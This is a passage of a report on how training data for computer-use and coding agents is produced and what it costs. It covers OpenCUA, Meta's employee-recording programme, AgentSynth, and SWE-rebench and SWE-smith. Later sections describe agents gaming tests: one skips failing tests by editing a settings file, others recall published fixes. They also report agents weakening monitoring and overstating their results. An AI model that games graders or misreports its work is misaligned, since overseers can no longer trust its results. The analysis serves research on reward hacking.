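The first two rows show how much results improved when the same recordings were better prepared. Adding more bare recordings helped only a little, but the same training method did much better once the recordings included reasoning. The problem therefore lay mostly in what the recordings contained, though it could easily be mistaken for a limit on what imitation can achieve.

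Besides adding reasoning, the full recipe gave the model several past screenshots instead of one and mixed in general training data. In a narrower experiment on about 17,000 recordings, replacing the shorter reasoning used in earlier work with long reasoning that reflected on errors raised the success rate from 11.5% to 15.3%. Training on a mixture of short actions, thoughts and full descriptions of the screen gave a success rate of 18.5%, compared with 13.1% for thoughts and actions alone. The model trained on the mixture still scored 16.9% when it wrote no thoughts during the test, so most of the benefit came from training on the reasoning rather than writing it out during the task.

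Correcting errors is especially important for imitation, because small mistakes accumulate over a long task. On a separate test in which reviewers listed the acceptable actions for each step, the 32B model chose one of them 79.1% of the time. If any other action had made the task fail, the model would have completed only about 6% of 12-step tasks (0.791<sup>12</sup> ≈ 0.06). But it completed 34.8% of the tasks on OSWorld-Verified, where its successful attempts averaged about 12 steps. The comparison is rough because the two tests use different operating systems, but the model must often have recovered from its mistakes or made harmless ones.

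The 72B model's 45.0% is weaker evidence for human demonstrations than the 32B result, because the 72B model also trained on 8,000 trajectories that OpenAI's o3 produced with the help of another model. The $32,000 also did not pay for all the trajectories behind these scores. The 7B and 32B models used 41,428, many of them from Moonshot's unreleased recordings. At $1.41 each, all 41,428 would cost about $58,000.

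In the same comparison, Claude Sonnet 4.5 had the highest score, 61.4%, and Claude 4 Sonnet scored 41.5% with the same limit of 100 steps. These results show that in 2025 a model trained mainly by imitation could match a leading company's product from a few months earlier, though not its newest one. Newer generations have since replaced both Claude models.

Once the recordings included reasoning, adding more of them kept improving performance. Increasing the Ubuntu recordings from 3,000 to 10,000 improved average performance on three benchmarks by 72%, and increasing the Windows and macOS recordings from 3,000 to 14,000 improved it by 125%. If performance grows in proportion to *n*<sup>α</sup>, where *n* is the number of recordings, α is about 0.45 in the first case and 0.53 in the second. Doubling the recordings would then improve performance by around 40%. Imitation was still improving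 performance at this scale, but this growth cannot continue indefinitely because no model can complete more than 100% of the tasks.

The models also completed more tasks when they had several attempts. The 7B model based on Qwen2-VL completed 18.4% of OSWorld tasks in a single attempt of up to 50 steps, and 39.2% in at least one of 16 attempts. A model can learn through RL from tasks it completes only sometimes, so demonstrations can be used to prepare a model for RL as well as in place of RL.

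### Labour, skill and consent

Wang and colleagues acknowledge that their dataset can grow only if more people record more tasks. Better recording software reduces the effort per task but does not remove it. Developers can avoid this limit by having models generate computer-use trajectories.

Annotators also may not know the best way to do a task. Someone might rename 50 files one at a time when a short script would do it in seconds. A model trained on the recording would learn the slow method, and written reasoning would not help, since it only explains the steps the person took. Paying more equally skilled people would have the same result.

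Requiring consent can also bias the data. Annotators had to agree to the collection of screen recordings, actions and system information, so people who understood the risks and refused are missing from the data. If people who handle confidential documents refuse more often, the agent will be trained on less of that kind of work. Wang and colleagues accept this bias in order to collect data responsibly.

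They also took several steps to protect privacy. The consent form prohibited recording private information, and nothing left an annotator's computer until the annotator chose to upload it. A member of the team then reviewed the recording, and GPT-4o rated its sensitivity. GPT-4o sometimes raised a false alarm, for example when a password field appeared on the screen but the person left it blank. Human reviewers judged such cases better but took more time.

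### Recording employees who are already being paid

Meta's Model Capability Initiative (MCI) seemed to avoid most of the labour cost. According to Reuters' *Meta to start capturing employee mouse movements, keystrokes for AI training data* (2026), the software ran on work-related applications and websites on US employees' computers, recording mouse movements, clicks and keystrokes and taking occasional images of the screen. An internal memo said that Meta's models struggled with actions such as choosing from dropdown menus and using keyboard shortcuts, and that employees could help "simply by doing their daily work".

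OpenCUA's annotators buy a book or format a slide only to produce a recording, whereas Meta's employees do work that Meta would pay for anyway. Each extra recording therefore costs Meta almost nothing in labour. If 10,000 employees each produced ten usable recordings a day, Meta would collect 100,000 a day, more than four times as many as AgentNet contains. At OpenCUA's annotation price, that many recordings would cost about $88,000 a day.

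However, saving money was probably not Meta's main reason. Platformer's *The week that Meta employees became training data* reports that Meta planned to spend up to $135 billion on AI infrastructure in 2026. In June 2025 it had also paid $14.3 billion for 49% of Scale AI, which built its business on collecting data from contractors. A million recordings at OpenCUA's price would have been a negligible expense by comparison. WIRED's *Meta Exposed Data Internally From Its Controversial Employee-Tracking Program* quotes Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, giving a different reason at a company meeting: "AI models learn from watching really smart people do things". He added that Meta's employees were, on average, considerably more intelligent than the contractors it could hire for this work.

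This reasoning concerns how capable an agent can become by imitating people more than what the demonstrations cost, because more capable demonstrators would raise that limit. In 2024, Alexandr Wang, who ran Scale AI before joining Meta to lead its superintelligence team, said that no store of valuable agent data existed and that companies would have to produce it.

Recordings of ordinary work also need more processing than OpenCUA's. An OpenCUA annotator starts and stops the recording, states the goal and submits one task. An employee may answer a message while editing a spreadsheet, or abandon one job and return to another later. Someone, or more likely a model, has to divide the day into tasks, infer the goals and decide which attempts succeeded. The recordings would also lack reasoning, and adding it at OpenCUA's price of $0.60 per task would cost $60,000 for 100,000 recordings.

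Ordinary work is repetitive as well. In The Next Web's *Meta CTO says employee-tracking data landed ‘where it wasn’t supposed to go’*, Andrew Bosworth, Meta's chief technology officer, says that the programme collected too much similar data: "Variance is far more important than a high volume of the same thing." Even if the thousandth recording of someone opening a calendar is free, the model learns almost nothing from it. OpenCUA avoided some of this repetition by limiting how many tasks annotators could record in each application.

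### The costs that replaced wages

The first problem was privacy. The software could observe employees using Gmail, so they asked how Meta would keep their health and financial details, and customers' personal information, out of the recordings. According to Platformer, Bosworth answered that they might prefer not to check personal email on a work computer. Business Standard's *Meta tried to turn employee activity into AI data. The plan backfired* (2026) reports that employees also worried about passwords, immigration documents and credit card details. According to Apostol's *Meta Pauses Model Capability Initiative (MCI) Over Data Security Concerns*, press reports in May said that the software collected more than Meta had described and stored it without encryption.

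Meta could not easily copy OpenCUA's safeguards. Spending one minute reviewing each of 100,000 daily recordings would take nearly 1,700 hours a day, or the full working day of more than 200 people. Recording is cheap because nobody has to stop and think about it, but that also means nobody checks what was recorded.

Meta initially gave employees no way to refuse. Compulsory recording avoids the bias that OpenCUA accepted, because cautious people cannot opt out. But it also turns people who would have declined into opponents of the programme. More than 1,600 employees signed a petition against it in May, and the number later passed 1,800. The petition warned of "breaches and unauthorized disclosure". Some employees also feared that the recordings would train their replacements, which was understandable because Meta announced the programme in the same week that it confirmed plans to lay off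 10% of its workforce.

The law limited where Meta could record. Ifeoma Ajunwa, a law professor at Yale, told Reuters that US federal law sets no limit on monitoring workers, and that state laws at most require employers to tell workers about it. Valerio De Stefano, a law professor at York University in Toronto, said that the practice would probably violate the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR). German courts allow employers to log keystrokes only in exceptional circumstances, such as when they suspect a serious crime. Meta therefore excluded its European employees. Asking them for permission might not have solved the problem. The Next Web's *Meta pauses its employee mouse-tracking program over data-security fears* (2026) explains that consent at work is suspect under the GDPR because employers have so much power over their staff.

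In June Meta let employees turn off the recording for up to 30 minutes at a time. Turner's *Meta Gives Workers Pause Button on Controversial Tracking Tool* attributes the change to complaints about privacy, battery life and control over when the software captured data. Bosworth later said that Meta expanded the opt-outs a couple of weeks after the launch because it needed varied data. The explanation in the press reports fits the timing of the protests better, although both reasons may have played a part.

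### The pause on 22 June 2026

Meta paused the programme on Monday, 22 June, after an employee reported that anyone in the company could read sensitive data from it. According to an internal notice that WIRED saw, the exposure affected employee data in 45,000 database tables. The records included private conversations, performance information, and full transcripts of employees' exchanges with AI systems. Meta's first attempt to fix the problem failed, according to eWeek's *Meta Halts Employee-Tracking Program After Employee Data Exposed*. Quartz (2026) reports that recording had still not stopped for everyone by that Monday afternoon.

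Meta said it had no indication that employees had improperly accessed the data. In an interview filmed in late June, Bosworth said a researcher working with the data had put a processed version in the wrong place. He said that no outsider had broken in and that Meta did not suspect bad intent.

Security is a continuing cost of such recordings because researchers have to divide, label and transform the files before training, and every copy can contain the same private material as the original. A mistake with one copy stopped Meta's whole recording programme. OpenCUA was less exposed to this risk because its annotators knew when they were recording and had agreed to publication of the results.

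Accounts conflict on whether the recordings ever trained a model, as Token Runner's *Teaching AI to Do Your Job* (2026) noted in late October. In April a Meta spokesperson confirmed that the data would help train agents, and Bosworth's account shows that at least one researcher was working with it by June. But according to Business Standard, by mid-September Meta had still not said how it used the data or whether it had trained any model on it.

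Meta's disclosures do not settle whether it has trained models on recordings of its employees. Its *Public Summary of Training Content* (2026), written for the European market, covers the Muse Spark model and data collected up to June 2026. It lists public data, data from other companies, information from Meta's products, and synthetic data, and answers "No" to a question about any other sources. It does not mention recordings of employees, but it says that Meta personnel "curated and enriched" the data, which could describe many kinds of work. Muse Spark reached the European market on 8 April, about two weeks before Meta announced the recording programme, so the summary is limited evidence about later models.

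The programme was still suspended in mid-September. Meta has said that participation would be optional if the programme resumed. Its recordings would then be biased, like OpenCUA's, towards people willing to be watched.

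## Trajectories generated by models instead of people (AgentSynth)

Instead of hiring annotators or recording employees, a developer can have an AI model do the tasks and produce the trajectories. But models fail at many tasks, especially long ones. To work around this problem, *AgentSynth* (Xie, Xu and colleagues, 2025), from the University of California, Berkeley, presents software that assembles a long task from short ones that a model has already completed.

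### From one easy subtask to a long task

AgentSynth works on the simulated Ubuntu desktop of OSWorld, the benchmark that also served to test OpenCUA's models. AI models fill six roles:

1. A proposer sees a screenshot and a persona, such as a final-year student at Kentucky Wesleyan College. It suggests a task of a few actions, in this case searching for the college's 2024 academic calendar.
2. An executor carries out the task in at most ten steps. GPT-4.1 describes each action in words, and a second OpenAI model turns the description into a click at exact coordinates.
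3. A verifier lists the task's requirements, picks out the relevant screenshots and decides whether the attempt succeeded.
4. If the executor finished only part of the task, a reviser rewrites the instruction to match what it did.
5. A follow-up proposer suggests another small task that starts where the last one ended. It knows which earlier suggestions failed, so it can propose something simpler.
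6. A summariser turns the finished chain into a single instruction.

In the student's case, the follow-up subtasks were to find the graduation date, open the calendar application, scroll back to June 2024, create an event with a note about bringing a gown, and add a reminder. The final instruction combines the date, the event, the note and the reminder. Summarising only the first few subtasks gives easier versions, so a chain of six subtasks yields six tasks. Xie and colleagues produced more than 6,000 tasks.

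### Why building forward is easier

Suppose a model completes a short subtask 70% of the time. If it receives the finished six-part task, every part must go right, and the chance of that is 0.7<sup>6</sup>, or about 12%. AgentSynth can replace a subtask that fails. With three tries at each link, and assuming that failures do no lasting damage, the chance of completing the chain is

$$(1-0.3^3)^6\approx 0.85.$$

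The pipeline also chooses each step based on the state it has reached, whereas a model given the finished task has to work out the intermediate steps itself.

Xie and colleagues tested this by asking the same model to write a long task in one go and then do it. They also gave the resulting tasks to a stronger agent based on GPT-5.1.

| How the task was made | Length in steps | Pipeline obtained a full trajectory | GPT-5.1 agent completed the finished task |
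|---|---|---|---|
| Written in one go | 5–10 | 64% | 60% |
| Written in one go | 10–20 | 33% | 51% |
| Written in one go | 20–30 | 11% | 48% |
| One subtask | About 5 | 65% | 62% |
| Three subtasks | About 23 | 57% | 20% |
| Six subtasks | About 45 | 52% | 14% |

At 20 to 30 steps, building forward worked about five times as often. It also let GPT-4.1 produce trajectories for tasks that a stronger model mostly failed. A model trained on these trajectories might therefore learn to do things that GPT-4.1 can't do on request, which would weaken the claim that an imitator can't outperform its source. Xie and colleagues did not train a model to test this. The instructions may also account for some of the difficulty, since people completed only 70% of a sample of 20 tasks with six subtasks each.

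The trajectories are not always good examples. In the graduation chain, the agent scrolls through the calendar month by month from March 2025, which is a slow way to reach a known date. *Step Rejection Fine-Tuning* (2026) notes that standard training on successful trajectories treats all their actions as equally valid. A model trained this way would learn the scrolling too.

The reviser raises a related problem, because if an agent sets out to make a pivot table but only selects the data, revision turns its attempt into a perfect demonstration of selecting data. Eysenbach, Udatha and colleagues (2022) found in *Imitating Past Successes can be Very Suboptimal* that methods that relabel experience with whatever it achieved and then imitate it do not necessarily improve the agent.

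### What the checker lets through

People reviewed a random sample of 100 AgentSynth tasks and agreed with the verifier's verdict on 88% of them. Xie and colleagues also altered trajectories that people had confirmed as successful. The verifier accepted 12% of those whose results now contained a small error, such as a file saved under almost the right name, and 94% of those with a harmless change, such as a resized window.

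The share of accepted trajectories that are wrong depends on how often the executor succeeds. If half of its attempts are right and the rest are near-misses, that share is about 11%, compared with 53% if only one attempt in ten is right. Most real failures are probably easier to spot than near-misses, but with the same verifier, the share will still be much higher on hard tasks than on easy ones. Starting from easy subtasks therefore makes the accepted data more accurate, as well as helping the executor succeed.

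### Is it really orders of magnitude cheaper than people?

Each AgentSynth step costs about 1.1 cents in model fees, and a typical trajectory has 50 steps. Xie and colleagues put the cost of a trajectory at about $0.60, compared with $0.55 for AgentTrek, $0.28 for Explorer and $0.27 for InSTA, three pipelines that generate web trajectories. Explorer's trajectories average only 7.7 steps according to *ANCHOR* (2026), so AgentSynth costs less per step than Explorer.

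More recent prices are similar. *ANCHOR* reports $0.47 per successful desktop trajectory, and *SAP* (2026) reports $0.49 per validated trajectory in which an agent calls software tools over several turns. *Fara-7B* (2025) estimates that generating and checking a trajectory with expensive models such as GPT-5 costs roughly $1. *AutoWebWorld* (2026) lowered the price to $0.04 by generating the websites as well. Each site follows a formal description of its possible states, so the environment can confirm success. Most of the money went to writing the reasoning for each step.

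Xie and colleagues call their method "orders of magnitude cheaper than human annotations". To support this, they estimate the cost of human annotation from the hours people spent on three benchmarks, assuming wages of $2 to $25 an hour.

| Benchmark | Source of the estimate | Hours per task | Cost per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| τ-bench | Inspecting over 40 trials per task, at an assumed 3 minutes each | 2 | $4–$50 |
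| OSWorld | 1,800 hours for 412 tasks | 4.4 | $8.80–$110 |
| TheAgentCompany | 3,000 hours for 175 tasks | 17 | $34–$425 |

These figures make AgentSynth between 7 and 700 times cheaper. But the hours were spent building and checking benchmark tasks, not recording people doing them. OpenCUA paid $0.88 for a recording, or $1.41 with model-written reasoning.

AgentSynth's trajectories are longer than OpenCUA's, so a fair comparison has to adjust for length. OpenCUA's annotators would take about 16 minutes to complete 50 steps. That would cost $2.40 at their rate of pay, $6.70 at $25 an hour and $0.54 at $2 an hour. At $0.60 per trajectory, a model is about four times cheaper than OpenCUA's annotators but no cheaper than the lowest-paid workers in the comparison. The model's advantage may be smaller, because the $0.60 covers only a typical completed chain and excludes chains that fail. If half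 the chains fail and cost as much as the completed ones, each usable trajectory costs about $1.20.

The saving would be much larger for work that needs highly paid experts, if a model can do that work. *Activity Frames* (2026) notes that models can generate synthetic trajectories only for tasks they can complete, so tasks involving logins and private data are underrepresented. AgentSynth excludes logins and sending email, so it misses much of the office work that Meta hoped to capture from its employees.

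### Keeping the rollouts that pass

AgentSynth's trajectories suit rejection sampling fine-tuning, which trains a model only on attempts that a grader accepts. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), a book on training language models, calls this "one of the most widely used yet least documented methods" in its field. *Deep Research* (2025), a survey of research agents, distinguishes between training a model on a stronger model's outputs (distillation) and repeatedly training it on its own successes.

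Models can generate trajectories on a large scale. *Marathoner* (2026) had the Kimi K3 model attempt 53,000 tasks in each of three agent programs, for a total of about 159,000 attempts. It then used the 40,820 successful trajectories, about 26% of the total, to train a model with nine billion parameters.

Barber and Denain's interviewees said that AI laboratories still use environments mainly for RL, but also reuse successful RL trajectories for supervised fine-tuning (SFT). One said that SFT was growing especially for agents that alternate between reasoning and calling tools. SFT can work with a single good trajectory, whereas RL needs several attempts that differ in quality. SFT is therefore more practical when good trajectories are easy to produce but a reliable grader is hard to build.

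A founder of an environment startup said that trailing labs tend to be more interested in SFT than in RL, because large RL systems are hard to get working and "it's easy to throw stuff into your SFT mix". This is one person's impression, and environment companies often can't see how customers use their products. If it is right, labs choose a method partly by how hard it is to engineer, apart from the price of data and any limit on imitation.

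In *SERA*, Shen, Tormoen and colleagues (2026) say they chose SFT over RL for their coding agent for a similar reason, as their team had only five people. They estimate that it cost $352 to match an RL-trained agent using SFT on model-generated trajectories, while that agent's training had cost $9,202. This 26-fold saving leaves out the cost of training the teacher model. They also say that the teacher's performance largely limits the student's, so RL may be the only way to improve once no stronger teacher exists. *CUA-Master* (2026) follows this pattern for computer use, with several rounds of SFT on verified trajectories and then RL to get past a plateau.

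### The price of coding trajectories in late 2026

*SWE-Trail* (Li, Yu and colleagues, 2026) collected five trajectories for each of 300 software issues using GLM-5.1, a model from the Chinese company Z.ai. The 1,500 trajectories took 1.914 billion tokens, and 345 of the trajectories resolved the issue.

Li and colleagues don't give a price in dollars, but published rates allow an estimate. Z.ai's *Pricing* page lists $1.40 per million tokens of new input, $0.26 for cached input (text that the model has already processed in an earlier call) and $4.40 for output. An agent rereads its whole history at every step, so most of its input is cached. In similar coding trajectories, Shen and colleagues found that 95.9% of tokens were cached input, 3.1% new input and 1.0% output. With that mix, a million tokens cost

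$$0.959\times 0.26+0.031\times 1.40+0.010\times 4.40\approx \$0.34.$$

The whole collection would then cost about $640, or $0.43 per trajectory and $1.87 per resolved issue. Without the discount for cached input, each resolved issue would cost nearly $8. These figures exclude the cost of the machines that run the code.

The estimate also excludes five earlier attempts per issue, which SWE-Trail uses to decide where extra effort is worthwhile. Counting them would roughly double the cost, though they also produced 292 successes. In one case, all five earlier attempts had edited a line and then kept reading files without testing the change. When a new attempt did the same, SWE-Trail briefly tried both reading more files and running the tests, then continued with the tests. Four of the five new attempts resolved the issue.

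Repeated sampling soon becomes poor value. A first attempt at every issue solved 58.4 of the 300 on average, while the fifth added only 3.4. Each newly solved issue cost about 17 times as much in the fifth round as in the first, and 212 issues remained unsolved after five rounds. Li and colleagues used SWE-Trail to give GLM-5.1 five more attempts at each of those, and it solved only 16. A developer would probably need a better model or a person to solve most of the rest.

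The number of successful trajectories also poorly predicts how much a student will learn. Li and colleagues trained their students on all 1,500 trajectories, including the failures. A version of SWE-Trail that ignored earlier attempts produced 37 more successes than plain sampling, but improved the main student's score on a multilingual coding benchmark by only 0.11 percentage points. The full version produced another 16 successes and improved the score by 2.33 points over plain sampling.

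### Is imitation still myopic after selection by outcome?

*Self-Supervised Scaling of Terminal Environments for Scientific Domains* (2026) writes the usual procedure as two formulas. The first keeps a trajectory only if its final program passes, and the second is the per-step imitation loss, which ignores an action's later consequences. The outcome therefore affects training only through the first formula, which changes the mix of actions in the data.

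If the attempts come from a model π<sub>θ</sub>, the probability of finding action *a<sub>t</sub>* after history *h<sub>t</sub>* in the selected data is

$$q(a_t\mid h_t)=\pi_\theta(a_t\mid h_t)\,\frac{P(\text{pass}\mid h_t,a_t)}{P(\text{pass}\mid h_t)}.$$

The fraction measures how much an action improves the chance of passing later. Helpful actions become more common in the data, and during training the student copies them without calculating their consequences.

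Suppose that in 2% of its rollouts a coding agent changes a settings file at step 3 so that the test program skips failing tests. The change has no benefit until the grader runs at the end, when these rollouts always pass. Of the honest rollouts, 20% pass, so 21.6% of all rollouts pass. If only passing rollouts are selected for training, cheating rollouts make up 2/21.6, or about 9%, of the selected data. If the student learns these proportions exactly and generates the next round of data, and the process repeats, that share rises to 34%, then 72%, then 93%. Every round uses a myopic loss, yet a plan whose benefit comes only several steps later becomes more common, much as it could under RL. Qin and Springenberg (2025) treat such training as a form of RL in *Supervised Fine Tuning on Curated Data is Reinforcement Learning*.

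Filters have let cheating through in experiments. *Countdown-Code* (2026) describes a test environment for reward hacking in which OpenAI's o4-mini generated the training data. About 1.2% of the 15,599 trajectories that passed the imperfect test were reward hacks. *Detecting and Suppressing Reward Hacking with Gradient Fingerprints* (2026) reports that fine-tuning on a poorly filtered set of rollouts lowered a small model's true performance from 19.6% to about 16%.

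The safety case for imitation depends mainly on who produced the attempts, because selection can't add behaviour that wasn't in them. If a developer records people and discards their failures, the model still copies only things that people did, and Cohen and Hutter's argument holds almost unchanged. If the attempts come from a model that imitates people, one round of selection can make a rare behaviour more common by a factor of at most one divided by the pass rate, or about four at *Marathoner*'s pass rate of 26%. Repeated rounds multiply the effect and remove this protection.

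The argument is weakest when the model generating the data was itself trained with RL, as when small models imitated R1. *Hy-Embodied-VLM-1.0* (2026), which describes a model for robots and other physical agents, uses this approach deliberately, on the grounds that RL is an expensive way to produce reasoning at scale. The RL-trained model attempted each question four times, and a filter that checked the answers with the same reward used in RL kept about a million examples. Any loophole in that reward could affect the data twice, once through the generator's learned behavior and again through the filter.

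Developers may be able to select trajectories less strictly without losing much. Shen and colleagues replaced software tests with a check of how many lines two versions of a code change shared, and found that how strict the check was made little difference to the student. Together with Li and colleagues' use of failed attempts, this suggests that students learn much of what they need from the way a capable model works, whether or not it succeeds. Weaker selection would reduce the pressure towards cheating, but the student would still copy any cheating the teacher had already learned.

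## Coding tasks built from GitHub repositories

Selecting trajectories by outcome and training with RL both need a grader. Graders cost least in coding because programmers had already written them. Most established software projects keep automated tests and run them after each change to confirm that the new code works and hasn't broken anything else. Nobody had the same reason to write automated checks for the layout of a slide, so developers of computer-use tasks had to pay for such checks or generate them.

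GitHub, a website where programmers share code, also links the tests to particular problems. A user reports a fault as an issue. A programmer proposes a change, called a pull request, and the project's maintainers decide whether to merge it into the main code. A merged pull request with tests can therefore become a training task, as happened with the Moto bug, and the merged change shows that the task can be solved.

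A repository seldom records the steps that led to a change, as Pan and colleagues noted of SWE-bench. Only the edit, one of the seven steps in the Moto demonstration, would appear in the repository. GitHub therefore supplies many graders but very few demonstrations.

### From 450,000 pull requests to 21,336 tasks

Badertdinov, Golubev and colleagues (2025), in *SWE-rebench*, describe how the cloud company Nebius turned this material into tasks without manual work on each repository. They started with about 450,000 pull requests linked to issues, from more than 30,000 repositories written mostly in Python and carrying licences that permit reuse. Their software then worked in four stages:

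1. It kept pull requests that maintainers had merged, that resolved a single issue, that changed between one and 15 files, and that added or altered tests as well as other code. About 153,400 remained.
2. A language model, Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, read each project's installation files and wrote up to three recipes for installing it. When a recipe failed, the model read the error messages and tried to correct it.
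3. The software ran the tests from the pull request before and after applying the fix. It kept a task only if at least one test failed beforehand and all of them passed afterwards.
4. A second version of the model labelled each surviving task for clarity, difficulty and the fairness of its tests.

Filtering, installation and testing left 21,336 tasks from 3,468 repositories. The first filter kept 34% of the pull requests, and installation and testing kept 14% of those, so about 4.7% of the pull requests became tasks. Installation caused much of the second loss, since the recipes worked for at least one task in only 31% of repositories. An agent that could type commands and see the results sometimes installed projects more successfully, but it used far more computing. The low yield matters little because the pull requests are free and the sorting is automated.

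The pipeline reliably finds tasks that run, but the labels from its fourth stage are a poor substitute for human review and only a weak guide to which tasks are fair. Badertdinov and colleagues trained the labelling model on the human reviews behind SWE-bench Verified and tested it on 413 held-out examples. It judged the fairness of tests correctly 67% of the time, compared with 56% for always giving the more common answer. On clarity it scored 79%, compared with 80% for the same baseline.

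### Planting bugs in working code

Building tasks from a project's history requires getting old versions of the project to run again, often with outdated versions of other software. *SWE-smith* (Yang, Lieret and colleagues, 2025) avoided most of this work by installing the current version of each project once and then adding bugs to it. An agent tried to install the project and run its tests, and a person then spent about eight minutes per repository checking the installation instructions. The software generated candidate bugs, ran the existing tests on each, and kept a bug only if it made at least one passing test fail. A language model then wrote an issue report from the changed code and the output of the failing tests.

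The candidate bugs came from several methods that differed widely in cost. To compare how useful the bugs were for training, Yang and colleagues trained a separate seven-billion-parameter model on 507 successful trajectories from each of four methods and tested each model on SWE-bench Verified.

| How the bug arises | Cost per candidate | Candidates that break a test | Cost per usable bug | Trained model's score |
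|---|---|---|---|---|
| A model is told to insert a mistake | 0.38¢ | 56.0% | 0.7¢ | 5.7% |
| A model rewrites a function from its description | 3.93¢ | 35.0% | 11.2¢ | 8.8% |
| A program alters the code by rule, for example by deleting a condition | About 0¢ | 40.2% | About 0¢ | 8.6% |
| A model undoes an old pull request | 5.53¢ | 33.8% | 16.4¢ | 9.2% |
| A program combines several existing bugs | About 0¢ | 96.9% | About 0¢ | Not compared |

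The scores are uncertain by about 1.5 to 1.8 points, so training on bugs that a program made for almost nothing worked roughly as well as training on reversals of real changes, which cost 16 cents each. Training on deliberately inserted mistakes worked less well. Those mistakes were also the easiest to fix, since Claude 3.7 Sonnet solved 802 of 1,000, compared with 507 of 1,000 for the rewritten functions.

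The collection has 50,137 tasks from 128 repositories and cost $1,360 in model fees, or 2.7 cents per task. It took one person about 20 hours. The $1,360 covers issue reports for only 10,000 of the bugs. At 2.54 cents each, reports for all of them would raise the total to about $2,430, and paying for the 20 hours at $50 an hour would raise it to about $3,430, which is still only seven cents per task. Tasks from one repository share one environment, which also saves storage. The collection takes up 295 gigabytes, while SWE-Gym's 2,438 tasks take up six terabytes.

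When tasks are this cheap, most of the money goes to attempting them. Yang and colleagues allowed up to $2 per attempt, many times the cost of the task. They used the tasks for imitation rather than RL. Claude 3.7 Sonnet made 17,906 attempts, 36% of which succeeded. SFT on 5,016 of the successful trajectories raised a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model from 6.8% to 40.2% on SWE-bench Verified. Cheap graders therefore lowered the cost of both imitation and RL, provided that a model produced the demonstrations.

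*DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025) lists 24,667 coding tasks for RL, which DeepSeek mined from millions of pairs of real issues and pull requests. If "millions" means at least two million, no more than about 1.2% of the pairs became tasks. An agent running on DeepSeek's own model built the environments. DeepSeek started with many times more pull requests than Nebius but produced a similar number of tasks, so the supply of pull requests probably didn't limit how many it could make.

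Newer projects get more training material from each real code change. *K2-Horizon* (2026) describes having a model read the full record of a pull request and write a new task description, in the form of a short request, a bug report or a detailed specification. Descriptions of larger changes tend to include more guidance, which evens out the difficulty. *SWE-at-Scale* (2026) reverses real fixes to produce examples of correct code becoming faulty. A model trained on these examples can then add bugs to code it has never seen, so the supply of bugs no longer depends on programmers making and fixing more mistakes.

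### Recording programmers instead

Without a priced dataset of human coding sessions, any comparison has to start from programmers' working time. Human reviewers judged that 100 of the 413 tasks in Badertdinov and colleagues' test sample would take more than an hour. If the average task takes one hour and a programmer costs $50 an hour, a demonstration costs $50, or about 700 times as much as a SWE-smith task. At that rate, demonstrating all 21,336 SWE-rebench tasks would cost about $1.1 million.

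It is fairer to compare the cost of a programmer's demonstration with that of a model's successful attempt than with that of a task, because a task does not include a trajectory. A successful attempt cost roughly $1.87 for GLM-5.1, which makes the programmer about 27 times as expensive. A company that spends billions on computing can afford this large difference, and the comparison does not apply to tasks that a model cannot solve, however much is spent. Test suites also make human demonstrations cheaper to check, because the same verifier can confirm a programmer's result.

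Recording programmers at their ordinary jobs would avoid the extra wages, as Meta tried to do with office work. But such recordings increasingly capture work done by AI. *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* examines sessions from SWE-chat, a public collection of transcripts in which people direct coding agents. In 1.9% of the SWE-chat sessions, the agent seriously weakened some form of monitoring or review without permission, and in 1.8% it seriously overstated what it had achieved. An agent trained on these sessions as if they were expert demonstrations would learn to imitate an AI model, including its faults.

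### Tests that reject good work and accept bad work

The programmers who wrote the tests in GitHub repositories wanted to protect their own projects, and they knew which solution they had chosen, so they had no need to allow for others. When OpenAI audited 138 suspicious tasks in SWE-bench Verified in February 2026, 35.5% had tests that only one particular implementation could pass. Another 18.8% had tests that checked for behaviour the task description never mentioned. In one such case, a pull request to the mathematics library SymPy fixed three faults in a function for modular roots. The task description covered only one of them, so models that fixed it correctly still failed. SWE-rebench excludes pull requests linked to several issues, which should remove tasks like this.

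Serious flaws affected 59.4% of the audited tasks, or about 82 tasks, which is 16% of the full benchmark of 500. If no model could solve those tasks without inside knowledge, a model without it could score at most about 84%. The best published score at the time was 80.9%, which left little room to measure progress. Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* page now labels the benchmark "Flawed".

In training, a narrow test can teach the model the wrong thing. Suppose eight of 16 attempts solve the problem, but only one happens to use the function name that the test expects. With DeepSeek's formula for comparing attempts, that one has an advantage of about +3.9, while the other seven correct solutions get −0.26, the same as the eight wrong ones. RL then pushes the model hard towards guessing or remembering names. If no attempt uses the expected name, all 16 get the same reward and the model learns nothing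 from them.

Tasks built from planted bugs should have less of this problem. The tests in SWE-smith passed on the original code, so the functions they call usually exist already, and an agent that restores the old behaviour will pass them. But these tasks cover a narrower range of work, because repairing something that used to work gives no practice in designing a new feature.

Tests also let poor work through. In METR's *Many SWE-bench passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026), maintainers reviewed code that AI agents had written and that had passed the benchmark's tests. METR, which evaluates AI systems, found that the maintainers would have rejected roughly half of it, even after adjusting for how inconsistent maintainers are. The agents dated from mid-2024 to late 2025 and, unlike human contributors, had no chance to respond to comments, so the result is better evidence about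 the tests than about what agents could do with feedback. A developer who rewards every passing solution still rewards many that maintainers would reject.

### Answers found elsewhere

An agent can also pass by finding the answer rather than working it out. Interviewees told Barber and Denain about models that looked up later versions of a repository. A developer can stop that by deleting the later history and cutting off the internet, but this is harder to do thoroughly. *Recall, not reasoning* (Compagna, 2026) describes tests of coding agents by the software security company Endor Labs. Claude Opus 4.8 at first seemed to do very well, but closer review showed that some scores were inflated because agents had used material left in their workspace and recalled the published fixes from training.

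Deleting files does not stop a model from reproducing a solution it has memorized. OpenAI used GPT-5 to prompt three other models about each SWE-bench Verified task for up to 15 turns, and all three could reproduce the original fix or the exact wording of the description for some tasks. GPT-5.2 had also solved 31 tasks that the auditors considered almost impossible. One of them required a parameter called `edit_only`, which the description did not clearly ask for, and the model's reasoning included the memorized detail that version 4.1 of the Django web framework had introduced it. The same problem can arise in training on public code, where RL would reward a model for reproducing a memorized fix as if it had solved the task. Even when a bug is planted, its solution is public, because the correct code is the version already in general use.

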